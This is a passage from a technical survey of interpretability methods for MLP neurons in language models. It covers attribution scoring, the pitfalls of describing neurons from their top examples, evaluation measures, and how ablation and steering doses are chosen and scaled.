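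RelP can miss a neuron that acts through one of the frozen quantities, for example by changing which earlier tokens a later attention block attends to. All three methods also assign a score of zero to a neuron with the same activation on x and x′, such as the one that prepares for a verb, whether singular or plural. Replacing a_i(x′) with zero in the formulas recovers these neurons, but also picks up many others that are unrelated to grammatical number.

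Exact patching is practical once there is a shortlist. Patching 50 candidates on 300 pairs of short sentences takes 15,000 runs, which is a small job, and the results replace the estimates for those candidates.

### Two hundred neurons for verb agreement

Arora and colleagues' study of Llama 3.1 8B is the most thorough test of attribution on MLP neurons. It tests subject-verb agreement with four sets of increasingly complex sentences. In the simplest set, the model is given "The parents" and should continue with "are". In the others, the subject is inside a relative clause ("The athlete that the managers"), or a relative clause or prepositional phrase separates it from its verb ("The secretaries near the cars"). Each set has 300 pairs for choosing neurons and 40 held-out pairs for testing the choice.

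They ranked the neurons by attribution score, kept the top k, and held all the others at their average activations. Faithfulness is the share of the margin that survives:

F(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m(M) is the average margin of the whole model, m(C) is the margin when only the chosen set C keeps its own activations, and m(∅) is the margin when every activation is set to its average. Completeness applies the same formula to the model with only C ablated, so a low value is good despite the name. For example, if m(M) is 2, m(∅) is 0, C alone gives 1.9 and the model without C gives 0.1, then faithfulness is 0.95 and completeness is 0.05.

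With integrated gradients, the neuron sets still had to be somewhat larger than sets of SAE features to reach the same faithfulness. RelP, the scoring method used to get the figure of about 200 neurons, removed that difference. Those neurons brought faithfulness close to 1 and completeness close to 0, matching the SAE features. The same neuron at two tokens counts twice, so the number of distinct neurons may be lower.

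The comparison was fair to the SAEs. Arora and colleagues took them from Llama Scope, a public collection, and let each SAE's reconstruction error enter the set as an extra unit. This error is the part of the activations that the SAE's features miss, and neurons have no equivalent. MLP neurons kept their advantage over the model's other coordinates when the search used sentences without their singular or plural counterparts, and results on two Gemma 2 models supported the same conclusions.

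Better scoring alone apparently doesn't close the gap between "neurons" and SAE features if it is applied to the wrong coordinates. When Rezaei Jafari and colleagues applied RelP to Pythia-70M with the same units as Marks and colleagues, SAE features still far outperformed "neurons", although the model's small size may also contribute.

The figure of 200 is less encouraging for single-neuron steering than for circuit research. If the neurons contributed equally, each would supply 0.5% of the margin, far too little to change a verb except where the model was almost undecided. Real contributions are unequal, so a usable neuron might be found at the top of the ranking. Because the ranking averages over sentence pairs, a neuron that is decisive in a tenth of the sentences can score the same as one that adds a little everywhere, so it is worth keeping the score for each pair.

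### The neuron that changed its meaning with the corpus

To learn what a candidate neuron does, researchers usually run the model over a large corpus and read the passages that activate the neuron most. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that this method can be badly misleading. BERT is an older transformer that turns a sentence into vectors. The "neurons" they studied were the 768 coordinates of the final-layer vector at a marker token that stands for the whole sentence, not MLP neurons.

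The roughly 625,000 sentences used to study neuron 221 came from four sources: Quora questions, passages from a question-answering dataset based on Wikipedia, other Wikipedia text, and novels. Among the Quora questions, those that activated the neuron most strongly were about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. Among the question-answering passages, the top sentences opened with a date and reported an event, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. In the top sentences from novels, characters took things out of a briefcase, a pocket and a coat. A researcher who used only one of these sources would have reached a clear but wrong interpretation of the neuron.

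To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues had annotators look for patterns in lists of ten sentences. Each list held the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction in the same space, or a random selection. The annotators did not know which lists were random selections. Two people read each list, and both found a pattern in 80% of the neuron lists and 14% of the random selections. Neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four sources.

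Both annotators found a pattern in 82% of the lists for random directions, so the neurons were no easier to interpret than those directions. This fits the argument about privileged bases and suggests that MLP neurons might be easier to interpret. Relying on a single corpus is still risky, however, because two of the three causes that Bolukbasi and colleagues identified have little to do with the type of unit.

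One cause is that each corpus covers a narrow slice of language. A simple classifier could tell from BERT's vectors which source a sentence came from, so the most extreme sentences in each source came from different regions of the space. A second cause is that people tend to see patterns, and the annotators differed in how many they reported, from about 0.6 to 1.6 per list. A third cause is specific to spaces like BERT's, where similar sentences lie close together. The sentences farthest out in any direction are therefore often neighbours, and they share a topic even if the direction does not encode it.

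Within any one source, a word's frequency rose or fell steadily with activation for 23–30% of the combinations of word and neuron, but this held in all four sources for only 1.9%. Someone looking for a steering neuron needs this consistent kind of response, but can't distinguish it from the rest using a single corpus.

### What the strongest examples leave out

Top-example lists can also miss responses that activate the neuron only moderately, even when the lists draw on several corpora. Twenty passages from a sample of two million tokens show only 0.001% of the neuron's activations. A response that peaks at 60% of the neuron's maximum may not appear in the list, even if it is a hundred times as common as the response at the top. Steering would still affect that response, because ablation removes the neuron's contribution at every token, including those with moderate activation.

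Descriptions based on a neuron's top examples start to fail even on passages that still activate it very strongly. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) used a judge model to compare the automatic descriptions that Arora and colleagues used for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with descriptions from a new method called ROTATE. On passages ranked 100th to 500th by activation, the judge model chose ROTATE's descriptions in 63–69% of comparisons. Compared with another method based on top examples, ROTATE did about equally well on the top 100 passages and clearly better on the next 400.

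ROTATE multiplies one of the neuron's input weight vectors by the unembedding matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The scores roughly form a bell curve if the vector mixes many concepts, but if it encodes one concept, a few related tokens have extreme scores and the rest are close to zero. ROTATE therefore turns the vector slightly until extreme scores dominate as much as possible, and records the resulting direction as one "channel". It then masks that channel's tokens and repeats the process, for a total of 50 rounds.

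The channels correspond to part of what the neuron does. When Avrahamy and colleagues removed one from the neuron's gate vector, activations on matching passages fell towards zero and those on other passages barely changed. But the channel descriptions are far from a complete account, even for the passages that activate the neuron most strongly. A judge model was shown one such passage with the right channel's description and four wrong ones, and it chose correctly in 49–60% of cases, where guessing would give 20%.

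Sampling the neuron's whole activation range gives a more direct view. A researcher sorts all the tokens in a sample by the size of the neuron's activation, divides them into bins from strongest to weakest, and reads the same number from each. It's best to sort each corpus separately and mark the signs, because a gated neuron's negative activations often have a different meaning from its positive ones. The weak bins are usually hard to interpret, but reading all the bins at least shows how much of the neuron's activity the proposed concepts cover.

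### Several descriptions for one neuron

Two recent methods automate part of this work and give a neuron several descriptions. In one, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, 2025) take 1,000 excerpts spread evenly over the top 1% of a neuron's average activations, which includes much weaker activations than a list of the top twenty. A text-embedding model turns the excerpts into vectors, a clustering algorithm sorts them into five groups, and a language model describes each group based on the 20 excerpts that activate the neuron most.

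PRISM scores a description of a neuron by having a language model write ten texts that fit the description, then comparing the neuron's activations on these with its activations on 1,000 unrelated texts. The score, AUC, is the chance that a fitting text activates the neuron more than an unrelated one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Model (MLP neurons) | PRISM, best of five descriptions | PRISM, average of five | Rival method, one description |
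|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |

Kopf and colleagues emphasise the score of the best of the five descriptions, but having five attempts gives PRISM an advantage over methods that make only one. The average score is more useful for finding out everything a neuron does, and in Llama it is close to chance. PRISM also produces five groups however many concepts a neuron responds to, so it measures how similar the five descriptions are to distinguish neurons with one concept from those with several. In a small study with seven people and eight units, these similarity scores agreed well with human ratings. One neuron in GPT-2 XL that OpenAI had listed as possibly having a single meaning received five quite different descriptions.

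*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) can vary the number of descriptions from neuron to neuron. One language-model agent reads the passages that activate a neuron most strongly and writes down every pattern it can find. A second agent splits these patterns into single conditions, and a clustering step merges similar ones. A final agent rewrites each remaining description up to five times. After each rewrite, a simulator model predicts the neuron's activations from the description, and the description's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

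Liu and colleagues ran NeuronScope on 200 neurons in each of four layers of three models. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found 4.5 to 5.5 concepts per neuron, depending on the layer, and correlations of 0.39 to 0.52 between predicted and actual activations. In Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B, they found 2.2 to 2.5 concepts per neuron and correlations of 0.55 to 0.66. Rewriting accounted for 0.05 to 0.10 of these correlations. They compared NeuronScope only with a version that left out the rewriting, so the results don't show whether it beats other approaches. A correlation of 0.52 means that the predictions account for about a quarter of the variation in a neuron's activations.

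NeuronScope's examples suggest that different ways of counting concepts explain much of the apparent conflict between five concepts per neuron and the finding by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues that most neurons have one dominant mode. One Llama neuron, for example, responds to towns with universities, such as Corvallis and Pullman. Its three descriptions are the word "Rolla" (a university town in Missouri), towns known for an institution, and the names of any towns. These describe a single concept at three levels of generality. Liu and colleagues also chose the neurons that were active most often, which are probably less selective than most.

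The splitting and merging can also drop something the neuron does respond to. The first draft for another neuron mentioned words like "calculate" and "compute" as well as comments and faulty code, but all six final descriptions are about code and its symbols. Someone who relied on them when steering with that neuron would not know that it might also affect arithmetic. Reading the early drafts as well as the final list takes a few minutes and guards against this.

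### Testing a description

A description of a neuron can have low recall or low precision, and the two cause different problems for steering. Recall is the share of the neuron's active tokens that fit the description. When recall is low, the neuron also responds to things the description doesn't cover, and steering may disturb how the model handles them. Precision is the share of fitting tokens on which the neuron is active. When precision is low, the neuron is inactive on some of the target inputs, so ablating or scaling it will leave the model's behavior on those inputs unchanged.

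*N2G* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) was an early tool evaluated on both precision and recall. It built a graph of words and contexts from ten of the twenty passages that activated a neuron most, then used the graph to predict strong activations in the other ten. In a small six-layer model, precision fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.45 in the last, and recall fell from 0.85 to 0.67. The test was easy because it left out passages that activated the neuron less.

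Many published tests measure only recall or only precision. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) illustrate the problem in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* with six pictures (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and a neuron that responds only to pets. The description "animal" has perfect recall, because every picture that activates the neuron shows an animal. The description "dog" has perfect precision, because every dog activates it. Only a measure that combines recall and precision ranks "pet" above both. One such measure is intersection over union, the number of pictures that fit the description and activate the neuron divided by the number that do either or both. It gives 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal".

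Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two sanity checks. One deletes a random half of the labels that mark where a concept occurs, which makes the concept too narrow. The other doubles the number of labels by adding random ones, which makes it too broad. A sound measure should give a lower score in both cases. They tested 18 measures on vision and language models and required the score to drop for more than 90% of neurons. Five passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1 (which combines precision and recall), intersection over union, and the area under the precision–recall curve.

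Both of PRISM's measures, AUC and the difference in average activation, fail the check with deleted labels because the score dropped for only 53% and 60% of neurons, respectively. A description that covers half of what a neuron responds to can therefore score as well as one that covers everything, and this is the error that leads to unexpected side effects. The difference in average activation has the same weakness in searches for candidate neurons. A neuron that responds to plural subjects and closing brackets gets the same score on verb-agreement prompts as one that responds only to plural subjects.

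Even correlation, the best measure overall, fails if half of the test passages are those that activate the neuron most strongly, because correlation then behaves like recall. OpenAI's 2023 project on automatic neuron descriptions tested its descriptions this way. Oikarinen and colleagues report that when Jing Huang and colleagues re-examined those descriptions the same year, some with very high correlations had rather low F1 scores. Huang and colleagues also distinguished observational errors, where a description is wrong about when the neuron is active, from causal errors, where it is wrong about what the neuron does to the model's output.

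A description that accurately predicts when a neuron activates can still be wrong about what steering the neuron does. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Arora and colleagues found 257 neurons with high attribution scores, chose 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups. Steering five of the groups changed the model's top answer in ways that matched their descriptions. The descriptions in the sixth group, "state", looked just as relevant, but steering it did not change the top answer, though it may have shifted that answer's margin over the alternatives.

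### A record for one neuron

It helps to put the results of such a search into a short record. The numbers below are invented, for an imaginary neuron that came up in a search for verb agreement. The sample has a million tokens from four corpora. Activation mass is the sum of the sizes of the neuron's activations, ignoring their signs, and it shows how much ablation would remove in total. After dividing the tokens into four bins by activation size, someone has read 100 tokens from each and assigned them to concepts. A concept's share of the whole is then

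share(c) = Σ_b M_b · s_{b,c}

where M_b is the bin's share of the neuron's activation mass and s_{b,c} is the concept's share of the mass within that bin.

| | Strongest 0.1% of tokens | Next 0.9% | Next 9% | Remaining 90% | Whole range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bin's share of activation mass | 20% | 30% | 30% | 20% | 100% |
| Plural subject before its verb (positive) | 90% | 60% | 30% | 5% | 46% |
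| Closing bracket in code (positive) | 5% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 15% |
| Collective noun such as "team" (negative) | 0% | 10% | 20% | 10% | 11% |
| Unexplained | 5% | 10% | 30% | 75% | 28% |

Plural subjects account for less than half of this neuron's activation mass over the whole range, although a list of top examples would have suggested that it responds almost entirely to them. The collective nouns are a related use, since "team" often takes a singular verb. The brackets are a separate use, so any test for damage should include computer code. A separate table for each corpus would show that the brackets hardly ever occur in the novels.

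Reading more tokens would explain some of the unexplained share, because a concept that makes up 1% of a bin has a 37% chance of not appearing among 100 tokens. Other concepts may never get a name because, as Barez and colleagues point out, a model can use concepts that have no natural human description.

How much the unexplained part matters depends on the planned change. Ablating this neuron would remove a contribution that is 28% unexplained. Adding a constant to its activation would change every token equally, so the weakest bin would account for 90% of the total instead of 20%. If the labels are spread evenly within each bin, about 70% of that change would fall on tokens where the neuron's activity is unexplained.

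## Choosing how to change the neuron and by how much

Researchers mostly use five operations to change a candidate neuron's activation. Each replaces the activation a with a new value, which changes the residual stream by the new value minus the old one, multiplied by the write direction w. The table applies them to a hypothetical neuron that, over a large corpus, is inactive on most tokens, averages 0.5 and never exceeds 8.

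| Operation | New activation | Where a was 0 | Where a was 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean ablation | μ, the average over a dataset | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Scaling by s = 2 | s·a | 0 | 10 |
| Clamping to c = 6 | c | 6 | 6 |
| Adding δ = 6 | a + δ | 6 | 11 |

Zero ablation and scaling leave an inactive neuron inactive, so they suit questions about what the neuron contributes to something the model is already doing, such as choosing "are" after "The teachers". Clamping and adding also change the neuron's activation on tokens where it is inactive, so they can produce a behaviour that the prompt doesn't call for, such as a Chinese answer to an English question. Mean ablation also changes the activation on these tokens, but only slightly if the average is small.

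Where this neuron was already at 5, scaling and adding both push it above any activation it reaches in the corpus. Clamping keeps it below 8 but gives it the same value everywhere, so it no longer carries any information about the text. For this reason, *Language Arithmetics* (2025) uses addition to steer towards a language, raising each neuron by its average activation on text in that language, and describes this as less destructive than replacement. If a gated neuron is at −5, clamping it to 6 raises its activation by 11, while adding 6 raises it only to 1.

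One also has to decide at which tokens to change the neuron. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) scales neurons only over the relevant stretch of tokens when measuring the probability of a given text, but at every new token during generation.

### Staying within the model's normal range

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value to set a component to, because the component's outputs may not be centred on zero. This objection is weaker for MLP neurons than for most other units, because ReLU and closed gates often leave their outputs at or near zero. In image-recognition networks, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that setting units to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their mean.

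The effect of mean ablation depends on the dataset used to compute the mean. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that mean ablation deletes the information that varies across the dataset and preserves what is constant. Suppose a neuron activates at 3 after plural subjects and at 1 after singular ones. The mean over an even mixture of the two is 2, so ablation sets every activation to 2 and removes the distinction. But if the mean is computed only from plural sentences, and those are the sentences of interest, ablation leaves their activation at 3 and the neuron appears to do nothing.

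The mean can also be a value that the neuron never takes. For example, a neuron that is at 0 on 90% of tokens and at 10 on the rest has a mean of 1. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) instead tries the most common value, which would be 0 in this example. Other options are to copy the activation from a different input (resample ablation) or to use the constant that raises the model's loss least, which *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) calls optimal ablation. For a first check, comparing the results of zero and mean ablation is usually enough.

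Setting a neuron to a value it normally takes can still put the model in a state that it never reaches by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove this for copying activations between inputs in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. In their simplest case, the joint activations of two neurons always stay within a circle. Suppose the circle has radius 1, one input gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). Copying the first neuron's value from the first input into the second gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle. Enough such copies will always produce a state outside the normal activations, unless those activations fill a box whose sides are parallel to the neurons' axes.

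Grant and colleagues regard such a departure as harmless if later layers still compute the same thing. It is harmful if the unusual state activates a pathway that normal inputs don't use, because the output may then confirm a hypothesis about the neuron for the wrong reason. The pathway may not matter to someone who only wants Chinese output, but it matters a lot to someone who claims that the model normally uses this neuron to choose its language.

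### Taking the dose from the right text

The neuron's own activations provide a natural scale for how much to change it. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) adds α·h_max·w to the residual stream, where h_max is the neuron's highest activation in a multilingual corpus. With α = 1, this raises an inactive neuron to h_max.

The choice of text used to set the scale matters. In *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons*, Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues (2025) compared several operations on the same sets of neurons in three small models. They steered many neurons at once and measured only the gate's output. The inputs were factual sentences in Indonesian, and the score was the share of sentences on which the target-language answer gained probability relative to the Indonesian answer.

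Clamping the neurons to their median activation on target-language text gave an average score of 88–90%, depending on the model. Clamping them to their maximum activation on the Indonesian sentence gave 64–79%, and adding that maximum instead gave 61–78%. The source of the value therefore mattered much more than the choice between clamping and adding. With Tamil as the target in the Qwen model, the score was 100% with the value from Tamil text and 1% with the value from the Indonesian sentence. This is probably because Indonesian barely activates the Tamil neurons, so even their maximum on that sentence is far too small.

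These scores exaggerate how much control the neurons give. Any gain in relative probability counts, however small, so a score of 100% does not mean the model answered in Tamil.

### The dose as a share of the residual stream

A neuron's usual activations give no warning of the dose at which the output will turn into repetition or scrambled text. To predict that, Liu (2026), in *Leverage Is Not Reach*, compares the neuron's contribution with the stream that it joins. (This is Hongliang Liu of the security company Palo Alto Networks, not the Liu of *NeuronScope*.) The framework has three quantities:

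B = ‖r‖ / ‖w‖

g = t / B

alignment = g / √(1 + g²)

Here r is the stream at the neuron's layer, t is the dose in units of activation, and the double bars mean the length of a vector. B, which Liu calls the coherence budget, is the dose at which the neuron's contribution is as long as the stream. For example, if the stream had length 40 and the write direction had length 2, B would be 20, and a dose of 5 would give g = 0.25.

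The third formula follows from Pythagoras' theorem. The write direction is usually almost at right angles to the stream, so r and t·w form the short sides of a right-angled triangle and the altered stream forms the long side. Alignment is the cosine of the angle between the altered stream and w. It is 0 without a dose, 0.71 when t equals B, and approaches 1 as the dose grows. Every later block normalises the stream before reading it, which discards its length and keeps its direction. Alignment measures how far that direction has turned towards w.

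The formula matched measured alignments to two decimal places in six models. For the few neurons that already have some alignment before any dose, the formula must be corrected to start from that value.

Liu then marks two points on this scale. The trigger is the alignment at which the behaviour changes, and the collapse ceiling is the alignment at which the text becomes incoherent. A neuron gives usable control only if its trigger lies below its ceiling. Liu concedes that this is close to a definition, so the framework is informative only as far as it can predict both points before anyone steers the neuron.

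### An arithmetic neuron and a language neuron

The clearest example is neuron 13312 in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. With a suitable dose, the model continues "3+4=" by rewriting the sum as a product, 3 × 4 = 12. Liu checked whether each answer exactly matched the product, so no one had to judge whether the behaviour had changed.

| Alignment | g | Turn of the stream | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.30 | below 0.31 | less than 17° | addition |
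| 0.30 | 0.31 | 17° | multiplication begins |
| 0.75 | 1.13 | 49° | first signs of collapse |
| 0.84 | 1.55 | 57° | approximate ceiling |

The text collapses at about five times the dose at which multiplication begins, so the dose does not have to be precise. If B were 20, multiplication would begin at a dose of about 6 and the text would collapse at about 31.

The other example is neuron 347 in layer 25 of Qwen3-4B, which switched the model's replies from English to Chinese on all 12 prompts. Asked in English what a computer is, for instance, the model explained in Chinese. The switch occurred even when the prompt told the model to answer only in English, just as the arithmetic neuron worked even after examples of addition in the prompt. For each of these neurons, Liu gave comparable doses to ten random neurons from the same layer, and none caused a switch.

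Both neurons steer the model only when the dose is negative, which means it pushes the residual stream against each neuron's write direction. Someone who tried only positive doses would conclude that neither neuron controlled anything.

The measured effect also depends on how many tokens the model generates. No arithmetic prompt switched within the first six generated tokens at any of 13 doses. The product first appeared by the eighth token, and larger doses did not make it appear sooner. The language neuron can act on the first token, but it takes longer near its trigger. Its delay fell from 96 tokens to one as alignment rose from 0.20 to 0.28. A test limited to the next token would miss the arithmetic switch and overestimate the smallest dose that changes the language.

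When Liu stopped steering partway through the answer, the model went back to addition on most prompts but usually continued in Chinese. It seems to have done so because the answer already contained Chinese, not because the neuron had changed lastingly. The unaltered model also continued in Chinese on 11 of 12 prompts when given a Chinese opening written by hand. Brief steering may therefore be enough to change the language, whereas the arithmetic neuron has to be steered throughout the answer.

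Near the ceiling, steering the language neuron still produces Chinese characters, but the text becomes repetitive. A detector that checked only for Chinese would count this as a success. Liu therefore also measured the share of distinct word pairs, or of distinct characters in scripts without spaces, and accepted a switch only if this share stayed high enough. Finding the ceiling requires at least this check, which is separate from the wider tests for damage.

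These were selected successes, each tested on about a dozen prompts. Liu also looked for a neuron that would make Llama answer in JSON, a structured data format, and found none among 1,200 neurons. A faster search of 57,344 neurons found many that made an opening brace more likely, but the best one produced valid JSON on only one prompt in four. A search for a neuron that reverses sort order also failed.

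### How far the limits can be forecast

Liu steered 24 randomly chosen neurons in each model to find the strength at which the text collapsed. In seven of eight models, this happened at an average of 1.4 to 1.8 times B. In Gemma 3 4B it happened at 0.31 times B, an alignment of only 0.30. The arithmetic and language neurons have triggers at about that level in their own models, so a similar neuron in Gemma would have almost no usable range. Liu attributes Gemma's fragility to its residual stream, whose length lies almost entirely in one dimension. A push small compared with the total length can still overwhelm the other dimensions, which carry most of the computation.

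Gemma 2 and 3 normalise the output of the MLP block before adding it to the residual stream, which limits what any one neuron can contribute. When Liu clamped four Gemma neurons to values up to ±80, alignment never exceeded 0.19. Adding the write direction directly to the stream avoids this limit, but the text then collapses at about 0.3.

In the main test, Liu predicted the ceilings of 15 further neurons in five models and fixed the predictions before dosing the neurons. The predictions used each model's weights, one run on ordinary text and a collapse factor for each family of models. The average error was 0.14, or about 0.07 excluding neurons in the last fifth of the layers. None of the 15 neurons controlled arithmetic or output language, so the test does not show how well the method works for those behaviours.

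An error of 0.14 in the predicted ceiling produces a large error in the predicted dose, because alignment flattens out at high doses. A predicted ceiling of 0.84 means the text should collapse at 1.55 times B. If the real ceiling is 0.70, it collapses at 0.98 times B, and if the real ceiling is 0.98, it collapses at 4.9 times B. The forecast is therefore useful for choosing the range of doses to test, but not for choosing the final dose.

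The framework was much less successful at predicting whether a neuron would give control at all. It was right for 11 of the 15 neurons, but always predicting control would have been right for ten of the 15. The weak point is the trigger, which Liu could only estimate from the type of behaviour. For the nine neurons with a measurable trigger, the forecast was 0.45 for eight and 0.60 for one, while the measured values ranged from 0.22 to 0.70. Liu also tried and failed to predict triggers from the response to small doses.

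The practical method is to measure B, then try doses from perhaps 0.1 to 2 times B (much lower for Gemma) with both signs, letting the model write a full answer each time. The trigger and the ceiling must be measured with the same sign. For one of the 15 neurons, Liu initially recorded a ceiling below the trigger because the text had collapsed under the sign that didn't control the behaviour.

### Why gradient attribution ranked these neurons low

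The language neuron ranked in the bottom few percent of neurons by gradient on the relevant tokens. The arithmetic neuron ranked last of the 61 neurons compared. A search that kept only the neurons with the highest attribution scores would therefore have missed both.

The reason is that a gradient measures the effect of a very small dose. As a function of g, the margin between the new behaviour and the old one is approximately

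m(g) ≈ m(0) + αg + ½βg²

where α is the slope at zero dose and β is the curvature. Gradient attribution uses only α. Suppose the margin of multiplication over addition is −2 without a dose, α is 0 and β is 40. The gradient is then zero, yet the margin crosses zero at g = 0.32. In the comparison of 61 neurons, the arithmetic neuron had a slope of nearly zero and the greatest curvature.

According to Liu, such a neuron pushes the residual stream in a different direction from the one that separates the two answers, and later layers turn this push into a different decision once it is large enough. This explanation is less certain for the arithmetic neuron, because Liu also says its write direction projects onto the answer direction at a mid-to-late layer. The neuron's effect also takes about eight tokens to appear, so it barely shows in the next-token margin.

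Gradient rankings are also biased toward neurons with long write directions, which tend to have larger gradients. But these neurons also have a smaller B and reach collapse at a smaller dose.

Liu tried ranking 200 neurons in two Qwen models by curvature, but those with the greatest curvature did not switch addition to multiplication. Liu instead found candidates by comparing average activations on two sets of prompts, which takes little compute, and then dosing the neurons. The criticism applies only to simple next-token gradients, since Liu did not test integrated gradients, and the results are not direct evidence about RelP.

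Unlike dosing, attribution estimates what a neuron contributes at its normal activations, and the arithmetic neuron may contribute almost nothing to ordinary addition. Most of the neurons that Liu studied had an alignment close to zero on ordinary text, whereas switching the model from adding to multiplying takes about 0.3. Such a dose may well be outside the neuron's normal range, where the warning from Grant and colleagues applies. Making the model multiply this way is enough for steering, but it is weak evidence that the model uses the neuron to choose between adding and multiplying.

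### Separating a neuron's concepts by activation strength

None of the five operations distinguishes between the concepts that a polysemantic neuron encodes. If each concept activated the neuron at a characteristic strength, one could target a single concept by changing the neuron only when its activation is near that strength. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2026) proposes this approach and reports that a neuron's activations form a roughly bell-shaped distribution for each concept, often with limited overlap between concepts.

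Their method takes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a neuron's activations on examples of one concept, and changes only the activations within 2.5 standard deviations of the mean:

a′ = φ(a) if μ − 2.5σ ≤ a ≤ μ + 2.5σ, and a′ = a otherwise

The function φ can be any operation, and in the main experiments it sets the activation to zero. If the neuron's activations for a concept have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.4, the method zeroes activations between 2 and 4. Another concept with activations around 6 would be unaffected.

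The "neurons" in these experiments are coordinates of a layer's output, not MLP neurons. Haider and colleagues changed 30–50% of them at once near the end of the model, trying to remove one class from a classification task, such as sports from a set of news topics, without affecting accuracy on the other classes. Accuracy on the target class fell about as much when they zeroed the neurons completely as when they zeroed them only when their values were within the range. It dropped by 74–87 percentage points in GPT-2 and 80–99 in Llama 3.2 3B. The two methods differed in how much they damaged accuracy on the other classes.

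| Accuracy lost on the other classes, in points | Zero everywhere | Zero within the range |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, news topics | 15.5 | 6.3 |
| GPT-2, emotions | 10.3 | 4.4 |
| GPT-2, encyclopaedia categories | 15.4 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, news topics | 66.0 | 48.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, emotions | 69.6 | 59.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, encyclopaedia categories | 91.2 | 66.3 |

Limiting the range always helped, but in Llama the other classes still lost roughly half to two thirds of the scale. General text prediction was damaged much less. Llama's perplexity on Wikipedia (a measure of how badly it predicts the text) was 7.0 for the unmodified model, about 8 with the range limit and about 12 without the limit. Some of this improvement must come from changing fewer activations. Zeroing the same number of activations at random would show how much comes from choosing the right ones.

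Haider and colleagues got even better results by scaling down activations within the range instead of replacing them with a general average. They multiplied each activation by a factor that was 0 at the concept's mean and rose to 0.5 at the edges of the range. Perplexity rose by only 0.4 to 0.6. For one encyclopaedia category, the other classes lost 21.5 points, compared with 55.1 under replacement.

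The poor results in Llama are consistent with the high overlap between its concepts. Across units and pairs of emotions, the overlap was below a quarter in only 4% of cases and above three quarters in 42%. For the encyclopaedia categories, the figures were 27% and 24%. Overlap was also high in the early layers of GPT-2, and distinct distributions began to appear only around the fifth or sixth of its 12 layers. "Limited overlap" therefore fits some units in some models, and one has to check it for each neuron.

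A wide range can also cover many of another concept's activations. A range of 2.5 standard deviations on either side of the mean covers about 99% of the target concept's activations. If a second concept has the same spread and a mean two standard deviations away, the range also covers 69% of its activations. Narrowing the range to one standard deviation on either side reduces this to 16%, but then it covers only 68% of the target's activations. The two means would have to be five standard deviations apart for the wide range to exclude almost all of the second concept's activations.

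Even if the concepts were perfectly separated, every change to the neuron would move the residual stream along the same line, whichever concept activated it, because a neuron has a single write direction. The range determines when the change occurs and φ determines its size, but neither affects its direction.

For the imaginary neuron from the previous section, a rule that zeroes the activation only when it is positive would spare collective nouns, which make it negative. The rule would not separate plural subjects from closing brackets, since both make the activation positive. Zeroing only the strongest 0.1% of activations would remove 7% of the neuron's contribution on brackets, but just 39% of its contribution on plural subjects. To remove more of the contribution on plural subjects and still spare the brackets, the rule would need information from outside the neuron, such as the output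 of a probe that detects whether the text is computer code.

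## Why changing one neuron affects some inputs and not others

Ablating a neuron may change the model's answer on one input but not on another. Much of this variation comes from differences in the neuron's activation, how strongly that activation affects the margin between competing answers, and how large the margin was before ablation. The rest comes from other neurons, which may promote the same words or change their output in response to the ablation.

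### From activation to answer

Changing a neuron's activation from a to a′ adds (a′ − a)·w to the residual stream, where w is the write direction. For small changes, the margin m shifts in proportion:

Δm ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂m/∂a

The slope ∂m/∂a is the number of logits that the margin gains per unit of activation. For scaling by a factor s and for adding a constant δ, this gives

scaling: Δm ≈ (s − 1) · a · ∂m/∂a

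adding: Δm ≈ δ · ∂m/∂a

Scaling a neuron's activation has no effect on inputs where the neuron is inactive, so the margin by which the model's answer outscores the alternatives stays the same. Adding a constant to the activation can change that margin on any input. With either operation, the answer flips only if the margin falls by more than its original size.

The slope is the dot product of the write direction w with the gradient of the margin with respect to the residual stream. Although w is fixed, the gradient depends on what the later layers do with the input, so the slope differs between inputs.

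Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga (2024), in *Neuron Empirical Gradient*, tested how closely a neuron's effect follows a straight line. They shifted the activations of randomly chosen neurons in seven models on factual questions and recorded the probability of the correct answer. For shifts of up to 2 in either direction, the relation was nearly linear (correlation of at least 0.95) in 92–97% of cases for six of the models and in 65% for Qwen2.5-7B. Random neurons are an easy test, because most barely affect the answer and very small effects tend to look linear. The linear formula fails for the arithmetic neuron that Liu studied, which has a slope of almost zero and takes effect only at large shifts.

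### Which answers flip

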